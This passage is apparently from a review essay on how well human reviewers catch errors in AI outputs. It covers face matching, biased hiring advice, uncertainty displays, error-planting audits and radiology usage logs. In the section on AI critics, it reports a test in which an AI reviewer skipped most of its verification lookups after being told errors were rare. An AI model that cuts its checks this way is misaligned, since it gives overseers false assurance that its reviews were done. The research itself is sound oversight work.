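A similarity score is a simple kind of explanation because it shows how close the software came to the opposite verdict. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared the score with the verdict alone. Only 10% of the study's 160 face pairs showed different people, which is closer to real identity checks than the usual 50%. People miss mismatches more often when they are rare. In earlier research cited in the paper, they missed nearly 50% of mismatches when these made up 10% of the pairs, and 25% when they made up half.

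Fifty-four people saw a similarity score and 56 saw only the label "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but people who saw only the label were more inclined to say "match". Their confidence also rose by about the same amount for every pair, including borderline pairs that the software only narrowly classified. People who saw the score changed their confidence less on those borderline pairs.

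Mueller and colleagues conclude that officials should see the score. However, bare verdicts may not cause bias, because the threshold of a third group, which had no help from software, did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the bare verdict. The score may instead have reduced a habit of saying "match" that develops when nearly every pair is a match. The software made no mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether a score helps people reject a wrong verdict. Carragher and Hancock tested similarity scores with software that made errors. Accuracy was 86.6% with scores and 83.5% in their separate experiment with bare verdicts, but Mueller and colleagues report that the scores gave no additional benefit.

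Even less evidence supports explanations that mark facial features. When a system reports a match, a heat map should show which regions the model treated as similar, according to *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024). *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) acknowledges that its maps show only local similarities, not global ones such as face shape, and leaves testing with human reviewers to future work.

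### The mistakes that real algorithms make

Howard and colleagues warned in 2020 that people might struggle to catch algorithms' errors because people and algorithms may rely on similar facial features. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using false matches from four commercial algorithms. Their 801 untrained reviewers saw the faces without any verdict, so the results measure how hard the errors are to spot when there is no pressure to agree with an algorithm.

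Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occurred only at lenient settings and 21% of those that also occurred at strict settings. At strict settings, the share ranged from roughly 17% to 29% across the four algorithms, although they were about equally accurate. An office that compared them only on accuracy could choose the one whose mistakes its staff are least able to catch.

Edakoth and colleagues present the effect of strict settings as an unintended risk, but strict settings also prevent most false matches. In a million comparisons between different people, a lenient setting that allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons would produce 1,000 false matches, and a strict setting that allows one per 100,000 would produce ten. At the study's miss rates, reviewers would let through about 90 of the 1,000 and two of the ten. The strict setting is still much safer, although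 each remaining error is harder to catch.

False rejections may be a bigger problem for the office. Reviewers failed to recognise 33% of the genuine pairs as the same person. If 10,000 reported matches included ten impostors, reviewers with these error rates would catch about eight of them and turn away or delay some 3,300 genuine applicants. The real number of false rejections should be lower, because the study used the genuine pairs that the algorithms scored lowest, and three quarters of all its pairs showed different people. But when impostors are rare, the check causes far more mistakes than it prevents, even with a modest false rejection rate.

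Checking the results of a database search is even harder. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people compared a face with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm and were right less than 70% of the time.

People can contribute more if they judge the faces independently of the machine. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged people's ratings with a machine's similarity scores. The combination generally beat the machine alone if the person was at most 0.092 less accurate than the machine, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most people who were less accurate than that made the result worse. With this method, nobody reviews the machine's result and decides whether to accept it, as a human overseer usually would.

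### Officials and advice that fits their expectations

Officials who follow an algorithm whether or not its output fits a stereotype will miss its errors about people in any group. If they follow it mainly when its output fits a stereotype, they will miss more errors about the stereotyped group.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested these two patterns separately in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants showed what the researchers call selective adherence. They were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether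 the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

Selective adherence did not appear in their third experiment, with civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. The results therefore show that selective adherence can happen, but not that it is usual among officials.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is the only experiment here that varied the explanation for public officials, but it measured trust rather than whether officers detected errors. Relying on their own judgement helps officers resist bad advice if that judgement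 is sound, but it also leads prejudiced officers to reject fair recommendations that contradict their prejudice.

### Discriminatory advice with the reasons on display

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, examined whether people correct discriminatory recommendations. The study came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its 1,411 participants were human resources or banking workers in Italy and Germany, not public officials.

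Each participant chose 12 times which of two applicants to hire or lend money to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. Of the participants, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

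The explanation made this obvious by showing a grade beside each characteristic, so "male" might have two plus signs and "female" two minus signs. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

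Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not following the grades blindly. But this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

Participants had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because they could see what was wrong with the advice, but many may have lacked the intention to correct it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The payments also rewarded good predictions, and in the researchers' tests the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%. Everyone who received advice saw the grades, so the experiment can't show whether people would have discriminated more without them.

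### From tables and faces to multimodal models

None of these experiments used a multimodal model. The face-matching systems analysed only images, and the hiring and lending models used tables of personal characteristics. The shift in threshold has appeared with both faces and word puzzles, so it will probably also occur when software analyses a photograph and a form together. Selective adherence depends on what the official believes about the applicant, so it could also occur with multimodal systems, and a photograph might strengthen it by making ethnicity more noticeable.

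The clear warning in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment is less likely to appear with a multimodal model. Their model had separate entries for gender and nationality, so the explanation could show a weight for each. A multimodal model may infer the same information from a face, a name or the wording of a letter. Its written explanation could then cite a gap in the applicant's employment without mentioning nationality, even if the same gap would not have counted against an applicant of another nationality.

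### Why one reviewer rarely sees discrimination

An official could detect that kind of unequal treatment only by comparing similar applicants, and even then the difference might be due to chance. Suppose face-matching software wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants from a large group and 4% from a small one. In a year, an official handles 900 genuine applicants from the large group and 100 from the small one, so the software wrongly rejects about 18 people from the large group and four from the small one. If the rate were 2% for both groups, the official would expect two wrong rejections in the small group, but chance alone would produce four or more about one year in seven. An office that handled 100,000 genuine applicants in the same proportions would find about 400 wrong rejections in the small group instead of 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

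Even this requires knowing which rejections were wrong and which group each applicant belongs to, and the official at the counter often knows neither. Tests such as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which measures gender and ethnicity bias in face verification by multimodal models, can use pictures with known identities and compare whole groups.

Discrimination can also arise from cases that nobody reviews. Suppose two districts each have 200 undeclared buildings, and the software finds 160 in one and 40 in the other because tree cover hides the rest. Even if an official checks all 200 reports and correctly confirms every one, owners of undeclared buildings in the first district are four times as likely to receive a bill. Checking the reports more carefully would not reveal this, because the evidence is in photographs that the official never opened.

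A reviewer's bias is just as hard to see in a single case. An official who catches 60% of wrong refusals overall might catch 70% of those affecting the majority and only 20% of those affecting a minority that makes up a fifth of the cases, yet each decision could have a reasonable justification in the file. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that the AI Act expects reviewers to detect discriminatory outcomes, although people sometimes add errors to fair outputs. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore calls for continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

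## Experiments on ways to strengthen the human check

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers showed people a machine's verdict, with or without an explanation, and recorded what they did with it. Other researchers have changed the review procedure, for example by hiding the verdict at first or by telling the reviewer that nobody will keep a record of it. A change that only makes reviewers more suspicious will also make them reject more correct outputs, so each remedy can increase false rejections as well as review time.

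### Answering before the machine does

Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to slow down hasty judgements long before they had AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the same idea, called cognitive forcing, to AI. The researchers showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Some designs showed the suggestions and explanations immediately. Three others made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

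When the AI had overlooked the crucial ingredient, people followed its mistake 64% of the time with the immediate displays and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate displays and 27% with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

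Across all the questions, the forcing designs had no advantage, with 57% of answers correct compared with 56%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a simple delay. A 30-second delay would add half an hour to a list of 60 X-rays. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which suggests that staff would try to get around them.

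### Doctors and a failing heart-sound model

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested having medical participants judge before seeing the verdict of a model that got worse as they used it. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. With each recording they saw one picture tracing the sound's strength over time and another showing its pitches. The supposed AI gave a verdict without a reason.

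The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its verdicts by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. Half the participants saw the verdict before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

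Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Judging before seeing the verdict did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict first. Every verdict in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also error detection rates, and a doctor guessing at random would have scored 50%.

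In the group that judged first, participants' initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they were giving up correct answers. In the last block, the AI disagreed with them only when they were right, so every switch to its verdict was a mistake. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

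The arrangement failed one of the two standards of success in every block. In the first block, participants did worse than the model would have done alone, and in the other three they did worse than unaided participants. Nine of the ten verdicts in the first block were right, so an accuracy of 81.5% means that participants rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct ones.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady first answers suggest it was not the main cause. The fixed order also leaves open how doctors would treat a model that started badly and improved, or one whose accuracy went up and down.

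The failure was unusually abrupt and complete. The model was wrong ten times in a row, while random verdicts would have been right on about half of these recordings. This should have made the fault easier to notice than a subtle one, but each block was short, and participants did not learn the right answers as they went along.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra warning that something was wrong. A multimodal system could develop this kind of fault if software mixed up two patients' files. This change began at the same time as the drop to 0%, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The mismatch may have made doctors less willing to defend their first answers, though it did not measurably worsen those answers.

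With 24 people per group and widely spread scores, the 12.5-point gap in the last block could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first gave no protection here than that it did harm. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and many still abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues accept that judging first takes more time but think it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

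### Displays of uncertainty

The heart-sound researchers proposed that software should give doctors better cues, such as a measure of its own uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three such displays. Their 192 participants, none of whom had a medical job, answered eight hard medical questions using written answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had been unsure of. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search the web.

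| Uncertainty display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 17.3% |
| Whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% |
| Each reasoning step | 48.1% | 18.0% |
| Each word | 42.7% | 11.4% |

No display significantly changed participants' accuracy or the time they took. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, which looks like another shift in threshold. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display. They may have relied on the diagram instead of checking for themselves.

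Language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a survey in which experts saw a prediction with its uncertainty score, and then an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. The explanations tended to lower the experts' confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but had a mixed effect on their confidence in wrong predictions with low scores. In all four cases where confidence rose, the experts said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. This agreement seems to have made them trust the diagnosis more, although agreeing about what makes an image hard to read is a poor reason to do so.

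Showing reviewers how uncertain a model is can also make them faster, though not necessarily more careful. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a model had drawn on MRI scans of the spine. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds and their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. Neither figure measures whether they found more of the badly drawn outlines.

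Experienced staff may not save any time. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that junior clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used an explainable assistant to structure and speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising its advice. A hospital would want senior staff to do this checking but would not have budgeted for the extra time.

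### Scoring an explanation against the image

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents two scores for vision-language models that answer a question about an image and explain the answer. The scores show a reviewer what is wrong with the explanation, which the model's overall uncertainty does not.

Visual Fidelity measures how many of the details in the explanation are really in the image:

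1. A language model reads the explanation and writes a yes-or-no question about each visual detail, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. A vision-language model looks at the image and answers the questions.
3. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

1. Software hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation.
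2. A language model turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon".
3. Another model estimates the probability P that the explanation implies each statement.
4. The score is **P(chosen answer) / ΣP(all possible answers)**.

In one example, the model is shown a photograph of a building with a clock and asked whether it is morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It wrongly answers "noon", explaining that there is a clock on the building and that the shadows show the sun at its highest point. The clock is there, but the shadows do not show that. Visual Fidelity is 0.50, the score that one "yes" and one "no" would give.

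The explanation never mentions the time on the clock. With the word "noon" hidden, it implies noon with a probability of 0.98, but also afternoon with 0.72. Morning gets 0.01 and dawn almost nothing, so Contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is a clear warning. The same explanation got 0.88 on an older score that checks only whether a text agrees with common sense.

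He and colleagues then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the images, as a blind user would have to. On multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. The rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which they doubted right ones fell by 5.3. This is one of the few remedies that reduced both kinds of mistake, so it seems to have improved sensitivity instead of just moving the threshold. Every version of the scores also did better than a random number shown in the same place, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing a number.

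The accuracy results leave out people who answered "unsure", so they would not show whether a display left more people undecided. The scores were also much worse at separating right from wrong answers on photographs taken by blind people. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to a strict answer key that marked valid answers as wrong.

The benefit may not carry over to a radiologist, who can check the details against the X-ray. Despite its name, Visual Fidelity also doesn't measure faithfulness, because an explanation would still score 1 if its details were true but had no effect on the answer. The scores seem most useful to reviewers who work from a summary, such as an official who reads a model's description of a photograph but never opens the file.

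### A second model as critic

Visual Fidelity uses one model to check another's work. Developers can extend this idea to a general critic that flags likely mistakes in each output for the reviewer. The critic does not tire, but it can miss the same things the first model misses or, like one of Ansari and colleagues' claim checkers, repeat the error it is supposed to find.

An AI critic may also neglect its checks for the same reason a person would. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which the model claude-sonnet-5-5 reviewed financial briefs written by AI. It could look up the original figures one line at a time, and nine lookups covered all of them. When the researcher told it that the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief. The briefs contained no images and the test provides no direct evidence about people, but the result fits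 the cost-benefit account of over-reliance well. A hospital that tells its AI critic that a model is 97% accurate may cause the critic to skip most of its checks.

False warnings are the main problem a critic creates for the human reviewer. Suppose a critic flags 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, it flags 70 wrong drafts and 90 correct ones. If the drafting model improves until only ten are wrong, the same critic flags seven wrong drafts and 99 correct ones. Reviewers would then learn that its warnings are nearly always false, and might miss the seven wrong drafts.

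### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

If software can identify doubtful outputs, an office could send only those to a reviewer and accept the rest automatically. This saves a lot of reading, but it can keep the reviewer from seeing the cases where they are most useful.

In the earlier example of 800 clear images and 200 faint ones, the reviewer caught 36 of the model's 40 errors on the clear images and 24 of its 60 errors on the faint ones. If software referred only the 200 faint images, the reviewer would have 80% less to read and would wrongly reject 14 correct outputs instead of 90. But the 40 errors on clear images would go unchecked, and the number of accepted errors would rise from 40 to 76. Even if the reviewer used the time saved to catch every error on the faint images, the total would only fall back to 40.

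How much uncertainty estimates help human reviewers depends on how well they match the model's errors. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) measured the uncertainty of a chest X-ray classifier with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts switched off and records how much the answers vary. Adding this measure to the model's ordinary output raised the score for detecting errors only from 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

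The same researchers gave the uncertainty measure to an AI agent that supports clinical decisions. Raw scores did not help the agent, but a yes-or-no warning that a finding was unreliable cut its confident misdiagnoses on such findings from 8.5% to 2.7%. This does not show whether doctors would respond the same way, but with a warning, the recipient at least knows what to do with the score.

Another option is to keep the person on every case and withhold the machine's doubtful suggestions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which studies how well models state their confidence about medical images, recommends this for clinicians because every suggestion takes time to verify and a confidently wrong one can bias them. The doctor then reads the hardest images without a wrong answer on the screen. But doctors may take a missing suggestion as reassurance, as the breast screening readers seem to have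 done when the software left a cancer unmarked. The screen would need to distinguish "no abnormality found" from "no reliable suggestion".

### Keeping a record of the machine's answer

Reviewers also consider what will happen to them if they wrongly overrule a machine. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether this affects their decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan to look for lung cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

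In the first session, the radiologists read the X-rays without AI. In the other three, a sham AI system called each X-ray normal or abnormal and was wrong on 12 of them, missing four cancers and raising eight false alarms. The radiologists were told before one of these sessions that the AI's results would not be saved, and before the other two that the results would be kept. In the final session, the system also drew a box around anything it called abnormal.

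| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | Unneeded scans recommended when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists were more likely to go along with a false alarm when the result would stay on record. The difference of 5.5 points was small but statistically significant. The effect on missed cancers was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The record seems to have made agreement the safer choice, even though accountability is supposed to make people more careful. Some radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study described the same pressure, saying they felt legally compelled to follow up a doubtful mark.

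The boxes reduced missed cancers significantly, which is odd, because the system drew no box on an X-ray it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they then put into searching the unmarked ones. Another possible reason is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time. Under the theory that a box makes an answer easy to check, the benefit should have been clearest for false alarms, but the improvement there was not significant.

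The study had only 20 decisions on missed cancers per condition (five radiologists, four cancers), so a couple of different decisions could change the result. It also had no session that combined boxes with deletion. The boxes helped radiologists accept the AI's true alarms rather than wrongly reject them.

If the hospital deleted the machine's answers, it could no longer find out how often its radiologists catch errors. It could instead keep the answers in a quality-control file outside the patient's record, though lawyers might still be able to demand that file.

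### Learning from what happened to patients

Reviewers might learn when to distrust a model if they found out how each case ended. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians across two experiments each treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered, which is far better feedback than any hospital can provide.

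| | First experiment, 105 physicians | Second experiment, 118 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, both labels | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug, both labels | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if labelled high sensitivity | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Treated, if labelled low sensitivity | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, high sensitivity (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness, low sensitivity (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
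| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the physicians on average still believed that the drug worked better for those with the "high sensitivity" label. In the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked.

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions helped hide that the labels were wrong. They gave the drug to fewer patients with the "low sensitivity" label, so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would have recovered, which makes the labels look right. To notice the error, a physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did, and the labels still influenced the physicians.

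These physicians had no images, patient histories or explanations, and they could not use their medical knowledge because the disease was fictitious. Every participant saw the outcomes, so the experiments cannot show whether seeing them helped a little. They do show that case-by-case feedback was not enough to overturn a false label. A table comparing treated patients across the two labels would have exposed the false label at once, but the researchers did not test one.

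In real hospitals, the feedback would also take longer. Doctors may discover a missed tumour only after months, and somebody has to follow up patients whose scans the model labelled normal. Doctors can discover that a "low sensitivity" label is wrong only if some of them reject it and give those patients the drug, which would do little for them if the label were right.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

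A hospital that adopts any of these remedies needs to know whether its own reviewers catch more errors as a result. It can find out by mixing known errors into the ordinary outputs and counting how many the reviewers reject.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with a real multimodal system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing, and generates reasons for the scores. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

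Given one planted error and one correct score, the experts would rate their agreement lower for the planted error about 77% of the time. This is well above guessing, but the conditions favoured the experts. They had already judged every video themselves, and the researchers had told them to verify the system's scores instead of copying them. The researchers had also removed planted errors that nobody could check from the video alone. The system's own subtle mistakes would probably be harder to catch.

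Planted errors take up reading time, and a useful estimate needs many of them. If a radiologist's true rate of catching errors is 60%, a test with 20 planted errors will typically give a result between about 40% and 80%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting 100 errors at a rate of one in every 100 reports takes 10,000 reports. The software must also reliably withdraw any planted error that the radiologist signs. The false rejection rate must be measured separately, on outputs known to be correct.

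The hospital also has to be sure which outputs are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The students recorded a diagnosis, saw a model's prediction with a confidence figure and a Grad-CAM heat map, and could then change their diagnosis. According to the published shares, they rejected 48% of the model's wrong predictions and 27% of its right ones, with right and wrong determined by the labels in the public database that supplied the images.

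A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call either way. The students had rejected 65% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the right ones among the remaining 27, judged by the panel's grades. Their decisions had not changed, so the difference came partly from leaving out the ambiguous images and partly from the new grades. The panel members also often disagreed with one another, so their grades are not necessarily closer to the truth than the original ones. A hospital could avoid this problem by planting errors only in cases that a biopsy or later scan has settled, provided that it included faint and difficult images as well as obvious ones.

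Timing records are an easier way to spot possible lapses in checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes looking for reviewers whose checks get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. A radiologist who speeds up may have become better at the job or may have stopped checking, and the hospital could plant a few errors to help find out which. The paper also suggests that people regularly do the task without AI to keep up their skills.

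## Surveys and records from hospitals, newsrooms and public offices

Few workplaces plant errors to test their reviewers, so most of what is known about reviewers on the job comes from their own opinions and from logs of what they accepted, changed and signed. These are much easier to collect than error detection rates, but they are also easy to misread.

### What reviewers say about explanations

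Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of their 51 studies of explained medical images (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Under their rules, a study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk however well it was run, and only a study with at least 20 could count as low risk. Since the median study had ten clinicians, size alone kept at least half of the studies out of the low-risk group. The reviewers call these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, but one enthusiast on a panel of eight doctors can noticeably raise the average rating. Of the 192 other papers that the reviewers excluded after reading the full text, 90 had no health professionals evaluating the explanations.

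Larger studies can have a different weakness. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people heat maps, feature charts and similar displays from seven scenarios, sometimes with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.26. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest among people who had seen few such displays before. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the system more because they felt they understood it.

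GPT-5.6 Sol was given a picture of each display and some background, but not the inner workings of the model that made the prediction. A clear paragraph about an unfaithful heat map would make the map easier to read but no more faithful. Truss and colleagues also acknowledge that their design could not objectively measure what people had understood.

Ratings like these can't show whether reviewers catch more errors, because people will like an explanation that makes every output more convincing as much as one that helps them check. Reviewers also don't know which errors they missed. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a paper on a model that reads CT scans and displays its reasoning, readers rated the statement "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions". A reader who hadn't noticed that the AI misled them would agree with it. The same readers reported that their average time per scan fell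 from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. The paper describes the results as preliminary perceptions and calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

Radiologists who use an AI tool every day can be unenthusiastic about it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that flags bleeding in the skull. Of these, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits.

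If radiologists really behaved this way, the software would seldom mislead them or correct their mistakes. Their stated distrust is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which clinicians often abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice. People may remember the alerts they dismissed better than the ones that influenced them.

### Fact-checkers and caseworkers

Interviews are more useful for finding out what reviewers lack. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren and colleagues interviewed professional fact-checkers, who wanted explanations that another person could replicate. These explanations would give the steps that led to the verdict, the specific evidence behind each step, and a clear statement of what the system could not find, none of which a confidence score or heat map provides.

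For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gave the staff a risk score calculated from administrative records. They had little information about how the software worked, but they knew things from the calls reporting the allegations that the records did not contain, such as who had made the allegation and why. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how often they disagreed with the score.

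The tool used tables of data, not images. Adding photographs or recordings would give the model more of the information that staff have, but would not change the pressure to agree.

### How often radiologists accept an AI finding

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers several years of ordinary use of an AI system at a large academic health system. The software checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists.

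Radiologists agreed with the software on 84% of its alerts and 97% of the scans it marked clear. They rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year but only 12% by the second year. The researchers say the drop could reflect learning, if radiologists found that the alerts were usually right, or automation bias.

The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the radiologists' decisions improved, because that depends on how many alerts were wrong. If 15 in every 100 were false alarms, radiologists who rejected 30 in the first year dismissed at least 15 real clots, and those who later rejected 12 accepted at least three false alarms, so the change was probably an improvement. But if 30 in every 100 were false alarms, the rejections in the first year could all have been correct, while the later radiologists accepted at least 18 false alarms.

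Records of how people used the display don't show conclusively how closely they checked the software. Radiologists who moved the pointer over about 8% of the alerts agreed with 81% of the software's positive findings, as did those who moved it over 45%. A middle group agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the group that used the pointer least was bypassing the system and the group that used it most was examining it closely. A hospital that tracked only agreement would see no difference between those two groups.

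Later scans provide some independent evidence, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, radiologist and software agreed that 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the rollout. This is reassuring about large harms, but a small change in missed clots would probably not affect death rates enough to be detected.

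### Disagreements and shared mistakes

Two smaller studies examined disagreements between radiologists and software. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists could consult fracture detection software if they wished. Among 567 confirmed fractures, the software found 57 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms than the software. The published percentages imply that the software was right in 76 of the 144 disagreements and the radiologists in 68.

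In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologist's report agreed fully on the number, size and location of nodules in 104 of 650 examinations. A chest radiologist reviewed the other 546 and agreed with the original report in all but two. The reviewer may have been inclined to support a colleague's report, but a result this lopsided suggests that the software was wrong in most of these disagreements. A high override rate is therefore probably a good sign here, although it is a bad one in the fracture clinic.

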